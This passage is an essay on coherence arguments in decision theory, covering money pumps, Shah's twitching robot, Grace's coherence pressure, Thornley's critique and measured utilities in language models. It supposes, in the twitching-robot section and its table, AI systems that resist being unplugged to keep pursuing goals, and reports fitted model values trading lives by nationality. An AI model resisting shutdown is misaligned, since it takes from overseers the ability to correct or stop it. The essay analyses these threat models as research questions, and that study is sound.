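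His argument doesn't exclude regret, even though a person who feels regret is upset about a chance that has gone. When Claire decides whether to pay the penny, the unpleasant feeling is still in the future and she can avoid it, whereas she can't do anything about a sunk cost. So the pump doesn't show that a person who dislikes regret is irrational, at least if the dislike is real and paying the penny does prevent the regret.

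### Is a good gamble something she wants?

Now suppose Claire expects no regret and takes no pleasure in daydreams. All she cares about in an outcome is the money, but she still prefers 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A. Thoma discusses an agent like this, whom she calls Frieda, in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018). Thoma asks whether Frieda's attitudes to gambles are among her ends, meaning the things she ultimately wants, or whether gambles are only a means of getting good outcomes.

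If attitudes to gambles are among Claire's ends, it is hard to fault her. Before noon she wants the best gamble available then, and after noon she wants the best one available after noon. At each point she does as well as she can by what she then wants. She pays the penny to get the gamble she wants now, knowing that she will want something else later.

This defence would excuse almost anything, even violations of state-wise dominance, the rule that we should prefer an option if its outcome is better in every state. Someone who loves security for its own sake might prefer a certain $10 to a coin toss that pays $11 on heads and $12 on tails. She will have less money however the coin lands, but if security is one of her ends, we can't say that she has served her ends badly.

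If outcomes are Claire's only ends, we can criticize her for paying the trader to go away, because she would have been a penny richer in every state if she had left the switch at B when he offered to move it. But we have no reason to insist that she act on her preference for certainty after noon. Thoma's example is the Cookie Monster, who wants only cookies and must decide whether to give up 40 of them for an even chance of 100. His desire for cookies doesn't determine which he should choose, so either choice is reasonable. Similarly, a desire for money doesn't determine whether Claire should take $24,000 or a 33/34 chance of $27,000. She can therefore leave the switch at B, against her preference, and avoid losing the penny without giving up her unusual preferences.

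Gustafsson would object that it is irrational to choose against one's own preference at the moment of choice, since that preference already takes account of everything one cares about. But this seems to treat Claire's attitude to gambles as an end when she decides whether to switch, but not when we count up her losses. Thoma thinks the usual arguments go wrong in this way.

Her dilemma seems to defeat the claim that money pumps can show, from an agent's own ends, that the agent must maximize expected utility. But Claire still has to notice the trap and overrule herself at the right moment, while an expected utility maximizer can avoid it just by following her preferences. Thoma grants that adopting such preferences is one good way to avoid the loss.

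### A robot that only twitches

Even if every rational agent maximized expected utility, that alone wouldn't let us predict what any of them would do. People on LessWrong sometimes illustrate this with a software version of the old recipe for making any pattern of choices consistent. They imagine wrapping a computer program in code that assigns a utility of 1 to the program's own output and 0 to every other output, then picks the output with the highest utility. The wrapped program maximizes utility and behaves exactly as the original did.

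Rohin Shah applied the same idea to whole histories, as part of a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some researchers had argued that a very capable AI system would avoid wasting what it values, that it would therefore maximize expected utility, and that it would therefore pursue its goals in ways that could be dangerous to people. Shah objected to the last step. Imagine a robot that lies on the ground and twitches. For any history *h* of the world so far and any action *a*, let

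*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if *a* is what the robot in fact does after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The robot maximizes this function perfectly, and it is no danger to anyone.

The construction needs some care if utility adds up over time. Suppose the robot's battery will last for ten more twitches, but spending one moment plugging itself in would let it twitch a thousand times. Plugging itself in would score 0, but each of the thousand twitches that followed would score 1, so a maximizer would plug itself in. To fit a robot that doesn't, we have to set every later score to 0 once the robot departs from its actual behavior.

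With that repair, the function fits any behaviour. If the robot breaks down, we can say that it wanted to break down at that moment. By contrast, a robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible might look the same at first, but it would have a reason to guard its battery and perhaps to get a second one. The worry about dangerous AI depends on machines being like this second robot, and the fact that a machine maximizes some utility function doesn't show that it is.

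### Pressure towards coherence

Grace agrees that any behaviour is logically consistent with maximizing expected utility, but thinks this is less important than it looks. A theory can make some behaviour much more likely without making any behaviour impossible. Also, an agent isn't coherent just because an outsider can find a utility function that fits its behaviour. Its coherence depends on the preferences it really has.

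One of her examples is an assistant program that buys someone a gym membership. It first offers $5 a week for the basic membership, then agrees to pay $7 for one that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It is now paying $6 a week for a membership whose only advantage over the $5 one is classes that the member can't attend.

Suppose the program contains something like a desire for a good membership and a desire to save money, and weighs them differently each time it compares two offers. Then it is wasting money by its own standards, even though we could invent a utility function that ranks this exact sequence of purchases first. If it can notice this and change itself, it has a reason to, and its makers also have a reason to change it. Competitors that waste less may also replace it.

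Grace also compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are happy to sit and talk, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are still, but we should expect the second to move once its couple settle their argument.

She then guesses at what agents become when they resolve such conflicts. If an agent sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue balls and sometimes as worth fifteen, it will probably settle on a figure such as twelve. It probably won't come to love some intricate sequence of purchases or develop an unrelated desire, such as to ride a dolphin. The resulting agent pursues roughly the same things as before, but with less waste. If that is right, pressure towards coherence usually leads to behaviour that looks goal-directed, and rarely turns an agent into Shah's twitching robot.

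Grace's argument is a good answer to the claim that coherence is irrelevant to behaviour, but it makes a much weaker claim than the one Shah attacked. Grace says that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and that people still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. Her argument also applies directly only to agents that have something like preferences inside them, which is hard to establish from behaviour. An agent that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays is under no internal pressure to stop, although an owner who doesn't share that preference might want to change it.

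### What a utility model predicts

Another way to answer Shah is to limit the utility functions we consider. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* first extends his point to every object in the universe. Even a rock perfectly maximizes the function that gives 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others. But the post argues that if it is a good idea to model something as an expected utility maximizer, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the person using the model.

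Suppose the robot has twitched left or right at random a thousand times. A utility function that singles out this sequence takes about a thousand bits to specify, as many as a record of the twitches, and it doesn't help predict the next one. By contrast, "she wants to reach the hotel" is a short description of a driver, and it also lets us predict that she will turn round if the road is closed.

A useful utility function has to be short, and it also has to predict an agent's behaviour without our having to look up that behaviour first. Shortness alone isn't enough because "do whatever this program does" is a very short goal for anyone who already has the program, which is why the absurd versions of Claire were so simple.

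We could instead limit what utility can depend on, as John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2024) does in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. In his toy world, the present state and the agent's action completely determine the next state, and the agent cares only about the state at some final time.

An invented example shows how much this limit rules out. A delivery robot can start the day at either of two depots, and from each it could finish at the harbour or at the station. It always goes to the harbour from the first depot and to the station from the second. If its utility depends only on where it finishes, no function that ranks one place above the other can fit both trips. If utility can also depend on where it started, fitting them is easy. (Complete indifference between the harbour and the station would fit them too, so we have to exclude that separately.)

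Many coherence arguments similarly assume that the agent would rather have more money or energy, which can be false. One participant in the debate over Shah's argument imagined a class of teenagers with a pretend stock market who don't care how much money they end up with but love to make the prices show funny numbers. Anyone who did care about the money could easily profit. Another participant replied that the teenagers would soon run out of money, so more careful traders would end up setting the prices. Both seem right, because losing money gives the teenagers no reason to change but does reduce their influence on prices.

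For the twitching robot, different limits have these results:

| What the robot is supposed to want | Does this fit its twitching? | What happens if someone reaches for the plug? |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever history actually occurs | Yes, and so would anything else | No prediction |
| As many twitches as possible | Yes, so far | It tries to stop them, if it knows how |
| As much charge as possible at midnight | No, because twitching uses up charge | It tries to stop them, if it knows how |

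The model makes predictions that observation could prove wrong only with a limit, and those predictions depend on the limit as much as on the axioms. Someone who forecasts that an AI system will resist being unplugged therefore needs evidence that the system cares about something it can get more of by staying on. The way the system is trained could provide such evidence.

### Are there any coherence theorems?

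The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked an earlier step in the argument about AI. As he sets it out, the argument has two premises. The first is that there are theorems which imply that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies, meaning strategies that are worse for it than another available one, unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. The second is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents won't pursue dominated strategies. The conclusion is that we will be able to represent these agents as maximizing expected utility.

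*There are no coherence theorems*, posted by EJT, replied that no such theorems exist, although people concerned with AI safety had been discussing them for about fifteen years. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't one of them, because it doesn't cover what happens to an agent whose preferences violate its axioms.

This matters most for completeness. Gustafsson's example is someone who has no preference between an apple and an orange but isn't exactly indifferent either. Suppose she also has no preference between the orange and a slightly bruised apple, although she prefers a sound apple to a bruised one. She starts with the sound apple. A trader offers to swap it for the orange, and then to swap the orange for the bruised apple. Neither trade goes against her preferences, but if she makes both, she ends up with something worse than she had.

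She can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She gave up the sound apple, so she refuses the bruised one and keeps the orange. Her preferences are still incomplete, and she has lost nothing by her own standards.

Gustafsson agrees that this pump doesn't force her to lose anything, since she might stop at the orange. He builds a longer one that does, but it needs extra assumptions. One is that she must avoid any course that might end in something worse than she could get by stopping now and can't end in anything she prefers to that. He also assumes that only the options still open to her should affect her choice. On that assumption her rule makes no sense, because by the time she sees the bruised apple she can no longer get the sound one.

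This may be a fair criticism of a person, but it is less persuasive about a machine. An engineer could program the rule, and the machine would avoid the loss whether or not we approved of its reasons. The engineer could then deliberately leave some of the machine's preferences incomplete without making it easy to exploit.

Several readers thought the title of Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* was unfair. One critic compared it to saying that there are no voting impossibility theorems. Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and everyone still calls this a theorem even though people can dispute the conditions. Thornley answered that he had taken his definition of a coherence theorem from earlier authors, and that nothing meets it.

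The dispute is partly about what "coherence theorem" means. If the term covers any proof that certain assumptions lead to expected utility, there are many coherence theorems. But Thornley's criticism of the argument holds whichever way the term is used. An agent's avoiding dominated strategies doesn't show that it maximizes expected utility without further premises, such as Gustafsson's, and those who rely on this inference have to defend those premises for the agents they have in mind.

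As a post coauthored by Jesse Clifton points out, even a successful money-pump argument shows only that someone who breaks a norm is *disposed* to play a dominated strategy. She may never meet a trader who makes the right offers. Gustafsson thinks this is irrelevant to whether she is rational, since rationality shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet. But whether she meets such a trader matters a good deal for predicting her behavior. If nobody ever exploits an agent's inconsistency, and the inconsistency is hard to remove, we have little reason to expect it to disappear.

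### Utilities measured in language models

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility functions in large language models. They described about 500 outcomes, showed a model two at a time and asked which it would prefer. They showed each pair in both orders to cancel out any habit of picking the first one. They then gave each outcome an average utility and a spread, because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions.

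For two outcomes *x* and *y* with average utilities μ and spreads σ, the predicted chance that the model picks *x* is

Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0.5 and both spreads are 0.5, the chance is about 76%.

The fit improved as the models became more capable. Preference cycles became rarer, and in the largest models they appeared in fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes tested. The larger models also valued gambles closer to the expected utility of their prizes. Some of the fitted values were disturbing. Those for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

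A good fit of this kind is informative because the method can fail. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and the researchers had only two numbers per outcome to fit the choices, whereas a wrapper like the one for computer programs could use a separate number for every answer. A model that answered at random, or that ranked an outcome high in one pairing and low in another, would have fitted much less well. So the answers have a structure that a utility function can summarize.

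But the fitted utilities are assigned to descriptions of outcomes, so a model could show the same framing effect as the students in the disease problem and still have no preference cycles and an excellent fit. Researchers can detect this only by rewording the descriptions and checking whether the utilities stay the same.

There is reason to doubt that they always would. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested survey-style measurements of language models' cultural values and found them highly unstable across different ways of presenting the questions. So when an exchange rate between lives comes from one form of question, we need to check it against other forms before treating it as part of what the model values.

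The format also makes it hard to detect incomplete preferences, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" has no way to indicate that it has no view. If it picks each answer half the time, the fitted utilities will make it look indifferent. We could test whether it is indifferent by slightly improving one of the outcomes, as with the 201st life in the disease problem, and checking whether the model then consistently picks that outcome.

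We also can't tell from a model's answers about described outcomes what it will do when it can bring one of them about. A model might rank outcomes consistently because it has learned how people write about them, yet the ranking might have no effect on how it books a flight or edits a file. We would have much better evidence that it has preferences about the world if the same ranking predicted both its answers under new wordings and its actions in tasks where it had to give something up.
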